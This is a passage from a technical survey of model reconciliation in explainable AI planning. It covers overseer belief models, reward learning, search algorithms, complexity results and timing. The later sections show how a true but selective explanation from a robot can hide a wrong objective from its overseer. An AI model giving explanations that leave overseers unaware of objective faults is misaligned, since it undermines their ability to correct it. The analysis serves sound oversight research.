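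### When the overseer plans imperfectly

The assumption of perfect planning fit poorly in one of the 2021 user studies, where 27 people judged a robot's routes on a map that might differ from the robot's and could give up a few points to get an explanation. Under the theory, they should have asked for one whenever the route was suboptimal on their own map, but about 40% of the time they did not. When the route was optimal on their map, they still requested one about a third of the time. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute these unnecessary requests to a scoring system that encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route.

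A simple repair is to relax the test so that the agent treats a plan as explained once its cost in the corrected model is within some margin of the lowest possible, assuming the person would not notice a smaller difference. The margin has to be chosen carefully, though. If the delivery robot reports the true costs of both routes and says nothing about its objective, the overseer compares 15 for the ward with 14 for the loop. With a margin of 2, the robot counts this as a full explanation, although the remaining difference of 1 is the only sign that the charge is missing.

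Noisy-rational models replace the fixed margin with a probability. The person usually prefers cheaper plans but sometimes gets it wrong, and is more likely to do so when the costs are close:

P(π) = exp(−β × cost(π, H)) / sum of exp(−β × cost(π′, H)) over all the plans π′ the person considers.

The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to the perfect planner of the 2017 paper.

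With β = 1, the delivery robot's overseer compares 12 with 10 and expects the loop with a probability of 88%. If the robot tells them about the lift, they compare 12 with 14 and expect the ward route with a probability of 88%. If it tells them instead that there is no charge, they compare 4 with 10, and that probability rises to 99.8%. The 2017 test treats the two explanations as equally good, because each consists of one edit and makes the ward route optimal. Under the noisy-rational model, the overseer still expects the loop with a probability of 12% after the first explanation and 0.2% after the second.

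The agent can also use the formula in reverse, to infer the overseer's beliefs from what they say. Suppose the robot knows that its overseer puts the routes at 4 and 10, and gives even odds on whether they believe in the charge. The overseer then says that they expected the loop. Somebody who believed in the charge would expect the loop 88% of the time, compared with 0.2% for somebody who did not. The robot can now be more than 99% sure that the overseer believes in the charge. If the overseer were very unreliable, at β = 0.1, the same remark would raise the probability only to 61%.

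This calculation relies on the robot being right about the costs the overseer has in mind. Random error in the overseer's planning weakens the inference, but a consistent false belief can make it wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* criticises earlier models on similar grounds, for typically treating poor choices as random noise or the result of a known bias.

### False beliefs that look like preferences

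*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) examines how wrong such an inference can go when a program learns a person's reward function from their ratings of a robot's behaviour. In the opening example, a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on slippery hardwood sensibly cleans everything except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. A user who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. A program that takes the rating at face value may learn that the user dislikes behaviour they would have approved of had they known about it.

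To measure the effect, Gong and Zhang simulated a robot that can move up, down, left or right on a grid of 49 squares, with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. The simulated person knows what they want but mistakenly thinks "up" moves the robot down and "down" moves it up.

Suppose the reward is at the top and the penalty at the bottom. The person wants the robot at the top but thinks "down" moves it up, so they expect it to choose "down" and give it a good rating when it does. A program that assumes the person understands the controls infers from their approval of moves towards the bottom that they want the robot in the corner with the penalty.

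Gong and Zhang calculate the expected rating from a noisy-rational model. It is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities with which the person would have chosen each of the robot's actions. If the robot takes two actions that the person would have chosen with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, and the expected rating on a scale up to 5 is 3. These probabilities depend on both the person's reward function and their beliefs about the robot, so Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, estimates the two together, searching for a combination that fits all the ratings.

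With the reversed controls, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned rewards in "the completely opposite direction", as Gong and Zhang put it. Their learned rewards were at distances of 26.7 and 23.3 from the true ones, compared with 12.2 for GeReL. GeReL recovered the pattern of the true rewards but not their exact values.

They also ran a study with people, in which a robot fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot can use an umbrella to stay dry, but may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a mobile robot without a human form. Each group had 12 members after the researchers removed unreliable responses. In the simulation, the humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants believed the reverse, rating its chance of spilling at 3.58 out of 5, against 2.92 for the mobile robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67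 against 2.83). From their ratings of seven demonstrations, GeReL correctly learned that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct learned the opposite.

The groups were small, and the reversal appears in the comparison between them, not in any one person's preferences. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) provides newer and stronger evidence for the underlying effect, from a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants first learned how a grid world worked, and then received written instructions designed to change their beliefs about it. The changed beliefs affected all three forms of feedback tested: choosing between two behaviours, correcting a path, and pressing an off switch. An overseer who switches off the delivery robot may therefore object to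 what it is doing, or may have misunderstood what it was about to do.

GeReL can separate a person's beliefs from their preferences only because it assumes a particular rule for how the two produce ratings. Gong and Zhang use this assumption to answer Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, arguing that the result applies when the person's way of reasoning is unknown. Their answer depends on how well the noisy-rational formula describes the way people give ratings. Even if the formula is right, several combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, so the method needs prior assumptions to choose between them.

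### Inferring the gap from a conversation

An overseer who has just seen something odd often says what puzzles them. What they say is useful evidence of their beliefs about the agent, and recent systems use language models to interpret it.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose one such system in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*. They also drop the assumption that one side is right. The robot and the person each start with a set of facts about the task, the surroundings, and each other's abilities and preferences, and neither set need be complete. The aim is to exchange facts until the following sum is as small as possible:

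distance between the robot's policy and what the person expects of it + distance between the person's policy and what the robot expects of them.

The exchange can start when the person interrupts, or when the robot notices that the person is not doing what it predicted and asks why. A language model identifies from the person's words who is missing a fact and what that fact is. If the robot is missing it, another language model rewrites the robot's planning model. If the person is missing it, the robot states the fact and asks the person to repeat it in their own words.

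This is a substantial change from the 2017 method, in which an overseer who expects the robot to spare the patients has a false belief about the robot. Here, the robot may instead lack information about the overseer's preference. But the formula measures only whether each side can predict the other. If the overseer learns to expect the robot in the ward, the first distance falls to zero even though the robot still wakes the patients.

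Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person and a robot host a dinner party, but report no results. Each starts with correct but incomplete information, and the truth is their combined information. The experiment would therefore test how well they share information, but not how they settle a contradiction.

The wheelchair-mounted robotic arm of Besch and colleagues, which lets its user correct the robot's beliefs about a drawer, has got further. The system never builds a complete model of the user. It starts from a question of the form "Why can't you do this with that object?", which already implies that the user thinks the robot could. A language model extracts the action and the object, and then goes through the robot's records in a fixed order:

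1. If the robot's database does not include this kind of object, it says so.
2. If the action is available after all, the robot says that it can do it.
3. If the robot has not located the object in the current scene, it says so.
4. If the action is blocked, the robot names the unmet precondition. Otherwise it says that nobody has trained it to do this.

Besch and colleagues tested parts of the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system was right every time about objects the robot had not located, and 78.8% of the time about unmet preconditions. Many of the errors came from names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of unusual terms raised the accuracy to 92.4%. The same language model did much worse when it had a photograph and the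 question but no access to the robot's records, so its general knowledge could not replace the robot's model.

Besch and colleagues asked the real robot the questions themselves and have not yet run a user study. Their system also handles only questions about what the robot cannot do, whereas the delivery robot's overseer wants to know why it did something. They leave questions about the best plan and about mismatched goals to future work.

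### What a wrong estimate does to an explanation

Even if the agent's estimate is wrong, each edit it communicates can be true, because the edits come from its own model. But a wrong estimate can lead the agent to choose the wrong edits to communicate.

Redundant edits are the mildest result of a wrong estimate. If the delivery robot wrongly thinks its overseer believes in the charge, it will tell them there is none, and they will learn nothing. The opposite error is more serious. If the robot wrongly thinks the overseer knows there is no charge, it will assume they compare 4 with 10 and expect it to go through the ward. It will therefore give no explanation, even though the overseer expected the loop.

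The robot can also be right about what the overseer expects but wrong about why. The overseer puts the ward route at 12 because they add a charge of 8 to a cost of 4. Someone who thought the ward was crowded might put the route at 12 with no charge, and would expect the loop just as strongly. If the robot mistakes its overseer for this second person, it will conclude that it can explain its choice with a single edit, by saying either that the ward route costs only 7 or that the loop costs 14.

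If the robot says that the ward route costs 7, the real overseer adds the charge and gets 15 for the ward route against 10 for the loop. The gap has grown from 2 to 5, so they are more puzzled. They will probably ask again, and the robot may discover its mistake. If the robot instead says that the loop costs 14, the overseer compares that with 12 for the ward route and is satisfied. They conclude that the robot took the patients into account and found the loop even worse, when its objective ignores the patients. The robot could have avoided this by asking what they thought the ward route cost without the patients. But its plan was already optimal in its estimate of their model, so by the 2017 test it had no reason to ask.

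## Computing the explanation

The agent has to choose which differences between its own model and its estimate of the overseer's model, which may be wrong, to mention. Fetch, the robot that tucks in its arm before driving off, has three differences to choose from, so it has eight possible explanations, including saying nothing. Ten differences would give 1,024. The agent has to search through these explanations, and testing just one can require solving an entire planning problem.

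### A model as a set of statements

Chakraborti and colleagues rewrite each planning model as a set of short statements, of six kinds:

- a fact holds at the start
- a fact is part of the goal
- an action has a certain precondition
- an action makes a certain fact true
- an action makes a certain fact false
- an action has a certain cost

An edit adds one statement to the human's model or removes one. Because edits must agree with the agent's own model, each eliminates one difference, and making all of them turns the human's model into the agent's. (Strictly, correcting a cost takes two edits, because the old number has to go before the new one comes in. The constructed hospital example counts this as one edit, as a listener would.)

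The table applies this to Fetch, whose own plan is to pick up, tuck, move and put down. It lists every combination of the three facts the observer lacks, with the cheapest plan in their model after each. (Fetch also has a separate action, "crouch", that only lowers the torso.)

| What the observer learns | Cheapest plan in their model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | No |
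| Moving needs a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving needs a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, it fails |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | No |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, it fails |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
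| Moving needs a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Yes, tied |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

### Four requirements

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by completeness, conciseness, monotonicity and computability.

A complete explanation makes the plan optimal in the corrected model. Four of the eight rows meet this definition. Other plans may be equally good, so a complete explanation does not guarantee that the observer would have predicted this one. An observer who knows that moving needs a lowered torso, and that tucking lowers it, may still wonder why the robot didn't crouch instead.

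An explanation is concise if it uses few edits. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the number of edits as a first approximation of how hard an explanation is to take in. The search also works if some edits carry a larger penalty than others, so a designer who knows that certain facts are hard to convey can make the search avoid them.

An explanation is monotonic if it stays complete whatever else the observer learns about the agent's model. The plan has to be optimal in the corrected model and in every model that further true edits can produce from it. Newton's laws are not a monotonic explanation of what pupils see, because those who go on to study Einstein have to revise them.

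The explanations that are easiest for the agent to compute tend to be long, so they take the listener more effort to understand. Computability and conciseness therefore often conflict.

### Four kinds of explanation

A plan patch reports every difference between the two models in the actions that appear in the plan. For Fetch it contains all three edits, because they all concern moving or tucking. The agent can compile it without search, but it may include irrelevant facts and omit relevant ones. If the hospital robot's overseer were wrong only about the lift, a plan patch for the trip through the ward would be empty, because the robot never uses the lift. A plan patch suits someone who wants to check what each step of the plan does.

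A model patch reports every difference between the models, which for Fetch means the same three edits. It is always complete and monotonic and needs no search, but it can be very long. It makes sense when there are few differences, or when an overseer will supervise the agent for long enough to need an accurate understanding of it.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of edits to the observer's model that makes the robot's plan optimal. For Fetch, it is the single statement that moving needs a tucked arm. This gives the observer the least to learn, but the explanation may not hold up as they learn more. If they later find out that moving also needs a lowered torso, but still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, they will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch. The robot's plan then looks as if it should fail, even though everything the observer has learned is true.

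A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of edits that rules this out. Chakraborti and colleagues give two edits for Fetch: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. These omit the requirement that the arm be tucked, which was the entire minimally complete explanation, but the plan stays optimal if the observer learns of that requirement later. The table shows that the tucked-arm requirement and the fact that tucking lowers the torso work equally well as a pair. So there can be several minimally monotonic explanations. A minimally complete explanation is never longer than these, but a given minimally monotonic explanation need not contain it.

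| Explanation | Edits for Fetch | Always complete? | Always monotonic? | Needs a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 | No | No | No |
| Model patch | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice also matters for the hospital robot. Its trip through the ward looks optimal to the overseer once they learn either that the lift is slow or that the robot's objective has no penalty for crossing the ward, so a search for a minimally complete explanation may return either one.

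Only the statement about the charge is monotonic. An overseer who has heard about the lift and then finds out about the detour will compare 15 with 14, and the trip is puzzling again. An overseer who knows there is no charge will find the ward route cheaper whatever else they learn: 7 against 10 with the detour, 4 against 14 with the lift, and 7 against 14 with both. (With a loop that cost 20, either statement would be monotonic.)

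Sreedharan and colleagues also define a narrower question than "why this plan?", in which the listener names an alternative and asks "why not that plan?" The agent then needs to show only that its own plan works and has a lower cost than the alternative. This is much easier to check because the program can add up the costs of the two plans without searching for the best one. This question works well when the overseer has already said what they expected, but answering it does not rule out a third plan that is better than both.

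### Searching from either end

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the human's model and works towards the agent's:

1. Take the untested model with the fewest edits, beginning with the human's model itself.
2. Run a planner to find the cheapest plan in it. If the agent's plan costs no more, return the edits and stop.
3. Otherwise, create a new model for each permitted edit, leave out any that the search has already seen, and go back to the first step.

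The first set of edits that succeeds must be as small as possible, because the search tries every smaller set first. For Fetch, the human's unedited model fails because the three-step plan is better there. The search then tries the three single edits one at a time and stops when it reaches the tucked-arm edit, so it tests at most four of the eight models.

Among models with the same number of edits, a pruning rule gives priority to those whose latest edit concerns an action in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently appears to have the lowest cost. An edit that affects neither plan leaves both costs unchanged, so the agent's plan still has the higher cost. The rule doesn't help with Fetch, where all three edits are relevant, but it would postpone an edit about how the robot opens doors.

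The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the agent's model and undoes edits. The goal is to find the largest set of facts that can be left out while keeping the plan optimal, no matter which of them the observer later learns. The remaining facts are the explanation.

For Fetch, the search can remove either the fact that moving needs a tucked arm or the fact that it needs a lowered torso, and the robot's plan is still optimal. If it removes both, the three-step plan works again, so the robot's plan is no longer optimal. Removing just the fact that tucking lowers the torso breaks the robot's plan, so every monotonic explanation must include that fact. The search can therefore leave out only one of the three facts, and the explanation contains the other two.

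This search has its own pruning rule. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan suboptimal, the search skips every larger set that contains it, because an observer missing the larger set could later learn some of those facts and end up with a model where the plan is suboptimal. On four problems from BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, with 10 differences each, this rule reduced the number of models to search from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

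Both searches spend most of their time checking whether a plan is optimal, so Chakraborti and colleagues also offer an approximate version of the first search that replaces this check with three easier ones. First, the agent's plan must work in the new model. Second, its cost must be lower than the human originally thought, or the plan the human expected must now fail. Third, every action in the agent's plan must contribute something that a later action or the goal needs, since a plan with a useless action can't be optimal.

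Passing these checks doesn't prove the plan is optimal. Suppose the hospital robot's true charge were 7, but its overseer believes it is 8. The approximate version would accept this correction as an explanation because the ward route falls from 12 to 11, even though the loop still looks better at 10. It would also reject the statement about the lift, because that statement neither lowers the ward route's total nor makes the loop less feasible.

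### How long the searches take

The 2017 experiments used the standard BlocksWorld, Rover and Logistics domains. The researchers created each human's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's. The table shows the ranges over four problems in each domain, with pruning switched on.

| Domain | Differences | Edits, minimally complete | Edits, minimally monotonic | Time, minimally complete | Time, minimally monotonic |
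|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 s | 305–1,101 s |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 s | 2,018–3,801 s |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 s | 9–14 s |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, a few edits were enough, and monotonic explanations took far longer to find. The monotonic explanations in Rover were no longer than the others, so an agent with up to an hour to compute could have given its listeners a lasting explanation without giving them more to take in. In Logistics, by contrast, nearly every difference mattered, so taking back almost any edit spoiled the plan and the backward search finished quickly.

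The pruning rule cut the first search's running time by 29% to 66% in BlocksWorld but by very little in Rover. The approximate search was hardly faster than the exact one in either domain. In Logistics it was faster on two problems, taking 36 seconds where the exact search took about 100, but it returned three edits where a complete explanation needed five.

The time can rise steeply with the number of differences between the two models. On one BlocksWorld problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with 3 differences, 109 with 5, 600 with 7 and about 6,850 (nearly two hours) with 10. Another problem with 10 differences took only 48 seconds. The size of the explanation also matters, because the search stops as soon as it finds one. Ten differences allow 1,024 models, of which 56 are within two edits of the human's model and 638 are within five.

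These experiments show more about speed than about the explanations people would need. Random deletions may not resemble real misunderstandings, and none of the tests included a false belief about a goal or a cost. Chakraborti and colleagues correctly say that this omission makes no difference to their methods, because the search handles all statements alike. But the results don't show how often an explanation would include an edit to the objective.

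### Why the problem is hard

In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) first established exactly how hard the basic problem is. Some explanation always exists, because the agent can report every difference, and compiling that list takes time proportional to its length. Finding a short explanation is the hard part. They ask whether a complete explanation with exactly k edits exists for a given number k, in models where every action costs 1.

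This question is among the hardest in a class of problems called Σ₂ᵖ. It asks whether there is a set of edits that makes all shorter plans fail, and this pairing of "there is" with "all" is typical of Σ₂ᵖ. Proposed answers to problems in the better-known class NP are quick to check, but an explanation is not, because checking it means showing that every shorter plan fails.

To prove that the problem is this hard, Sreedharan and colleagues start from a logical puzzle of the same form, which is to decide whether some variables can be given values that make a formula true whatever values the others take. They build a planning problem where the explanation sets the first group of variables through the starting facts, and each short plan assigns values to the second group. A short plan reaches the goal only if its values make the formula false. The agent's longer plan is therefore optimal exactly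 when the explanation solves the puzzle, so a fast method for finding explanations would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

Planning is even harder in general, because the shortest plan can be enormously long. But reconciliation starts from a plan, so only shorter plans matter. Finding a plan within a similar length limit is in NP, and therefore easier than finding a minimal explanation. These comparisons rely on the usual assumption that the complexity classes are different. The result makes it very unlikely that any method is fast in every case, though some cases may still be fast.

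### Using other planners

Later work tries to improve on testing one model after another. Sreedharan and colleagues' expectation-aware planning treats explanations as actions in the plan, so an ordinary planner chooses the route and the explanation together. Given 30 minutes per problem, it solved 39 of 75 test problems, while an approximate model-space search solved 22. It did worse than the search in only one of the five domains, one of the two with the fewest model differences.

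In this approach, the penalty for explaining affects what the robot does. In one example, the rescue robot in the damaged building incurs a penalty of 10 for most actions and 1 for each fact it reports. With these penalties, it takes its optimal route and reports two facts. When the penalty for each fact rises to 100, it takes another route through a door and reports only one. It doesn't need to say that the door is unlocked, because the commander can see it open. A designer can keep the robot on its best plan by setting the penalties for facts low enough. If the penalties for reporting every difference add up to no more than the gap between the best plan and the next best, the method returns an optimal plan with a minimally complete explanation.

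Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, keep the agent's plan fixed and turn the search for an explanation into a contest between a "leader" and a "follower". The leader makes up to k edits to the human's model and then carries out the agent's plan. The follower wins by showing that the plan failed or by reaching the goal in fewer steps. If the edits leave the follower no way to win, they are a complete explanation. This kind of contest is called Stackelberg planning, and planners for it already exist.

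They also try a version for planners that handle actions with several possible results (the "FOND" in the title). A solution has to succeed whichever result occurs, so they use the possible results to represent every action a rival plan might include.

Both versions deal only with differences in the starting state, but Sreedharan and Bercher show how to convert any other difference into one of these by adding a switch. For Fetch, the action "move" would require a tucked arm only if the switch is on. The switch starts on in the robot's model and off in the observer's.

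Their tests covered 100 problems with five differences each and a 30-minute limit. The Stackelberg version and plain model-space search without pruning both solved all 100, and each was faster on half of the 20 groups of problems. A logic-based method solved 70, and the version with several possible results solved only 18. On the largest problem, the Stackelberg version took 328 seconds and the plain search took 50. Sreedharan and Bercher think the plain search did well because the explanations were short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 edits. In BlocksWorld, where explanations were longest, the Stackelberg version was faster every time. So the plain search is a reasonable first choice when a few edits are likely to be enough.

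### Logic, probability and physical limits

Logic-based methods compare two collections of logical statements, as in the earlier example with *a*, *b* and *c*, instead of two planning models. They are more general because the fact in doubt need not be about a plan. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh published one such algorithm in 2021, which uses hitting sets to speed up the search. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in some collection.

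Sreedharan and colleagues argue that this algorithm does not solve the original problem. It mostly adds statements, and it removes a human belief only if that belief contradicts what the agent knows. Suppose Fetch's observer wrongly thinks that an unrelated action has an extra effect that opens a shortcut to the goal. This belief need not contradict anything, so the algorithm may leave it in place, and the observer will still prefer the shortcut.

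They also object that the algorithm first explains why the plan works and then why it is optimal. Some repairs that make the plan work also make a better plan possible, so the second explanation has to be longer. The critics include two of the original method's inventors, but their counterexamples are easy to check. Logic-based methods therefore suit questions about facts better than questions about the best plan.

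In the probabilistic version by Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, the explanation only needs to make the doubted fact more probable for the listener, though it should conflict as little as possible with their beliefs. This is useful if the listener is unsure of those beliefs, but it no longer guarantees that the plan will look optimal. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) computes the explanation through a dialogue, for robots that don't know the human's model.

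Many machines also have quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* extends reconciliation to these. It addresses a different question, which is why no plan exists when the human expects one. Its example is a warehouse robot with 10 units of charge. Crossing a floor cell uses 2 units, or 4 if the cell has an oil spill. The human doesn't know about the spills or some of the obstacles.

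The method considers each route the human might suggest, up to a maximum length. It first ignores the battery and checks whether the robot's map shows an obstacle blocking the route. If so, that obstacle is the explanation. Otherwise, it checks whether the battery would last according to the human's model. If not, the human would not expect the route to work, so there is nothing to explain. The remaining routes fail only because of something the human doesn't know about the battery. For these, the method finds a set of constraints that can't all hold together, but could if any one were dropped. If the set includes a spill, that spill is a likely cause of the failure.

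Explaining why one route fails took 0.2 seconds on average, while showing that every route fails took about 1,387 seconds. An overseer with a particular route in mind can therefore get an answer almost at once. The limit on length is unavoidable, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system of this kind has a plan.

### Order and timing

The original method treats an explanation as an unordered set of edits. But people hear one fact at a time and may revise their expectations after each. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two friends planning a shopping trip. One says that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that it is a holiday and the shops are closed.

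If Fetch reports all three differences, their order affects how many times the observer changes the plan they expect. If it reports the tucked arm first, then the lowered torso, and then the fact that tucking lowers the torso, the observer adds "tuck" to the plan, adds "crouch", and then drops "crouch". If it starts with the fact that tucking lowers the torso, then mentions the arm and then the torso, the observer changes the plan only once.

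Zakershahrak and colleagues look for the order that minimises the listener's total effort:

effort = sum, over all the edits in order, of the distance between the human's model before the edit and after it.

The distance is a weighted sum of features, including how many actions in the expected plan change and how much its cost changes. Inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights from the order in which people chose to warn someone about hazards in a damaged building. The learned ordering matched 23 of 27 choices in scenarios not used in training. In a second setting, an escape from a maze, changes to the actions carried far more weight than changes in cost. An agent could therefore get much of the benefit just by avoiding unnecessary changes to the expected plan. Learning the weights takes data from people, and trying different orders adds to the search, so the effort is worthwhile only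 when an explanation has several parts to put in order.

The agent can also spread the explanation over the task. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, have the robot explain each part just before it matters. Fetch would pick up the block without comment, since everyone expects that, and explain itself only before tucking its arm. They compare three rules for when the robot has explained enough to continue:

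- The plan the human expects must match the robot's from the start up to and including the next action.
- It must match only at the next action.
- At least one of the optimal plans in the human's model must match the robot's from the start up to and including the next action.

Under the first rule, later parts of the explanation must not make earlier actions puzzling again. The second rule drops this requirement and assumes that a busy person won't reconsider earlier actions. The second rule led to the longest explanations in the Rover tests, with seven or eight edits in total, compared with three to six for a minimally complete explanation. The third rule allows for ties, and the robot can check it by solving two planning problems, one for the best plan overall and one for the best plan that begins with the robot's actions. If the two plans are equally good, the robot doesn't need to explain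 anything. On the same Rover problems, explanations under the third rule needed two to five edits and took 2 to 50 seconds to compute, compared with 29 to 314 seconds for minimally complete explanations.

By the 2017 definition, the third rule should never produce an explanation shorter than a minimally complete one, because the robot's whole plan has to be optimal by the end. It did, most likely because the comparison program kept adding edits until the planner returned exactly the robot's plan, which is a stricter condition than optimality. The more dependable benefit is that each part of the explanation was short, averaging between 1 and 1.7 edits.

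Spreading out the explanation suits long tasks where the overseer is busy and mistakes are easy to undo. It is riskier if the overseer might want to stop the plan, because they may hear the decisive fact only after the robot has done most of the work. For example, the hospital robot could set off without comment and mention the missing charge at the door of the ward. For the first rule, Zakershahrak and colleagues use an approximate search that sometimes has to go back and change earlier parts of the explanation. The robot must therefore work out the whole explanation before it starts moving, and could just as well show it all to the overseer then.

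## Reading an explanation for a wrong objective

If the hospital robot reports at the ward door that its objective has no penalty for disturbing patients, the overseer learns that they were wrong about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues deal only with this mistake. But as with the robot that broke the light bulbs, when an objective edit corrects the overseer's model of the robot, the overseer should also judge whether the robot has the wrong objective.

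The finding may be harmless. In the constructed hospital example, a colleague might have removed the charge because the ward is empty that week, or the overseer might be remembering an old version of the objective. Otherwise it matters, because the robot would have taken the loop under the true costs with the charge in force. If the charge had made no difference to the plan, the objective might still be wrong, but this trip would have been right by the overseer's own standard.

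The overseer can only make this judgement if the explanation mentions the charge, and a true and complete explanation may leave it out.

### How a true explanation can hide the fault

The overseer has three false beliefs, about the lift, the detour and the charge. The table compares the costs the overseer would expect for the two routes after each combination of corrections.

| What the overseer has learned | Ward route against loop | Does the trip look optimal? |
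|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 against 10 | No |
| The lift is slow | 12 against 14 | Yes |
| The ward has a detour | 15 against 10 | No |
| Slow lift and detour | 15 against 14 | No |
| There is no charge | 4 against 10 | Yes |
| No charge, slow lift | 4 against 14 | Yes |
| No charge, detour | 7 against 10 | Yes |
| All three | 7 against 14 | Yes |

In the first four rows, the overseer still believes in the charge. The trip looks right in only one of these rows, where they know about the lift but not the detour. The slow lift makes the ward route appear better by 2, but the detour would add 3 to its total. So the overseer approves of a trip they would reject if they also knew about the detour.

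The 2017 search chooses at random between the two minimally complete explanations, "the lift is slow" and "there is no charge", so this overseer would learn that the charge is missing about half the time. A designer can change this by adjusting the penalties for different edits. If edits to the objective had a lower penalty than the others, the search would always report the missing charge. If they had a higher penalty, perhaps because the designer thinks people find rewards hard to follow, it would always report the slow lift.

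Asking for a monotonic explanation removes the element of chance, because only the statement about the charge is monotonic. In general, if a monotonic explanation contains no objective edit, the plan must stay optimal even after the overseer learns every remaining fact about the world. The overseer would then have the agent's domain but still have their original objective, so the plan must be optimal for that objective in that domain. The robot's trip is not optimal in this sense, because 15 is more than 14, so every monotonic explanation of the trip has to mention the charge. Chakraborti and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their definition.

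The result depends on how the models record costs. In the 2017 format each action has a single cost, so crossing the ward would cost 12 in the overseer's model and 7 in the robot's, and that one difference would combine the detour and the charge. "The loop costs 14" would then be a monotonic explanation, because crossing the ward costs less than the loop at 12, and still does at 7 if the overseer later learns the robot's figure. Even that correction would look like a fact about a corridor, so a designer who wants explanations to reveal a wrong objective has to record preferences separately from physical costs.

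### A right decision from a wrong objective

Without the detour, the ward route really does cost 4. The robot compares 4 with 14 and goes through the ward as before. With the charge in force, it would compare 12 with 14 and make the same choice. The overseer would therefore have wanted this trip if they had known about the lift, although the robot chose it without considering the patients.

The explanation "the lift is slow" is now monotonic as well. An overseer who hears it compares 12 with 14, and if they later learn about the charge, they compare 4 with 14. A search for the shortest monotonic explanation can therefore return this one alone, and nothing the overseer learns afterwards will make this trip puzzling again.

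The fault becomes visible when somebody repairs the lift and the loop costs 10 again. The overseer expects the robot to switch to the loop because the ward route costs 12 in the overseer's model, but it costs only 4 in the robot's model, so the robot stays in the ward. The charge is now the only difference between the two models, so any explanation has to include it, but by then the robot may have woken several patients.

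A monotonic explanation without objective edits supports only one plan, under the objective the overseer has in mind. It is not evidence that the agent has that objective. This is an inference from the definitions, not a claim that Chakraborti and colleagues make. An overseer who wants to check the objective should ask for every objective edit, including those the plan doesn't need. The agent can compile this list without a search, as it does for a model patch, but it may still leave out the missing charge if it wrongly thinks the overseer already knows about it.

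### When there is no objective edit to find

Sometimes the agent and the overseer agree on a bad objective. In the earlier case where the loop costs 16, for example, the robot's objective includes the charge of 8, which the overseer wrongly thought would prevent any disturbance. The two models differ only about the lift and the detour, so even a complete list of their differences contains no edit to the objective, and the overseer can't find the fault by comparing them.

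*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) covers a related problem, in which the user leaves subgoals unspecified. This can happen when the user and the agent understand the task differently. If the user also never thought of such a subgoal as part of the agent's objective, it appears in neither model, so reconciliation has no difference to correct.

The overseer could look at the reward function itself, but people often find this difficult. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a user study in which participants had to pick out reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than random choice. Several said they had to rely on intuition or become experts in the subject, and others found the comparisons slow and tedious. Overseers are likely to need help even when they can see the reward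 function, and several methods try to help by explaining the reward directly.

### Estimating the overseer's weights from one disagreement

*Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) starts from an action the user would have chosen instead of the agent's. The agent's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, so it can't see the true state and acts on its beliefs about it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as penalties and wages. The method assumes the user knows the features but may weigh them differently.

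Their method looks for non-negative weights that minimise

sum of the differences between the estimated weights and the agent's weights,

on the condition that the user's action is worth at least as much as the agent's under the estimated weights. A planner estimates what each action is worth, and an optimisation program tries different weights until it finds a set close to the agent's that makes the user's choice reasonable.

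In their example, a program sends two people to repair heating and air-conditioning systems at three locations. A fault that lasts too long incurs a penalty of 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. At one point all three locations have faults, and the program sends both people to location 1, but the user would have sent one of them to location 2. The method estimates that the user gives the penalty at location 1 a weight of 0.680, compared with the program's 1, and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. The system then tells the user that they seem to give this penalty about 70% of the program's weight. At the estimated weight, the penalty at location 1 would be 170, still higher than at the other locations, so the user may well agree that location 1 is the most important.

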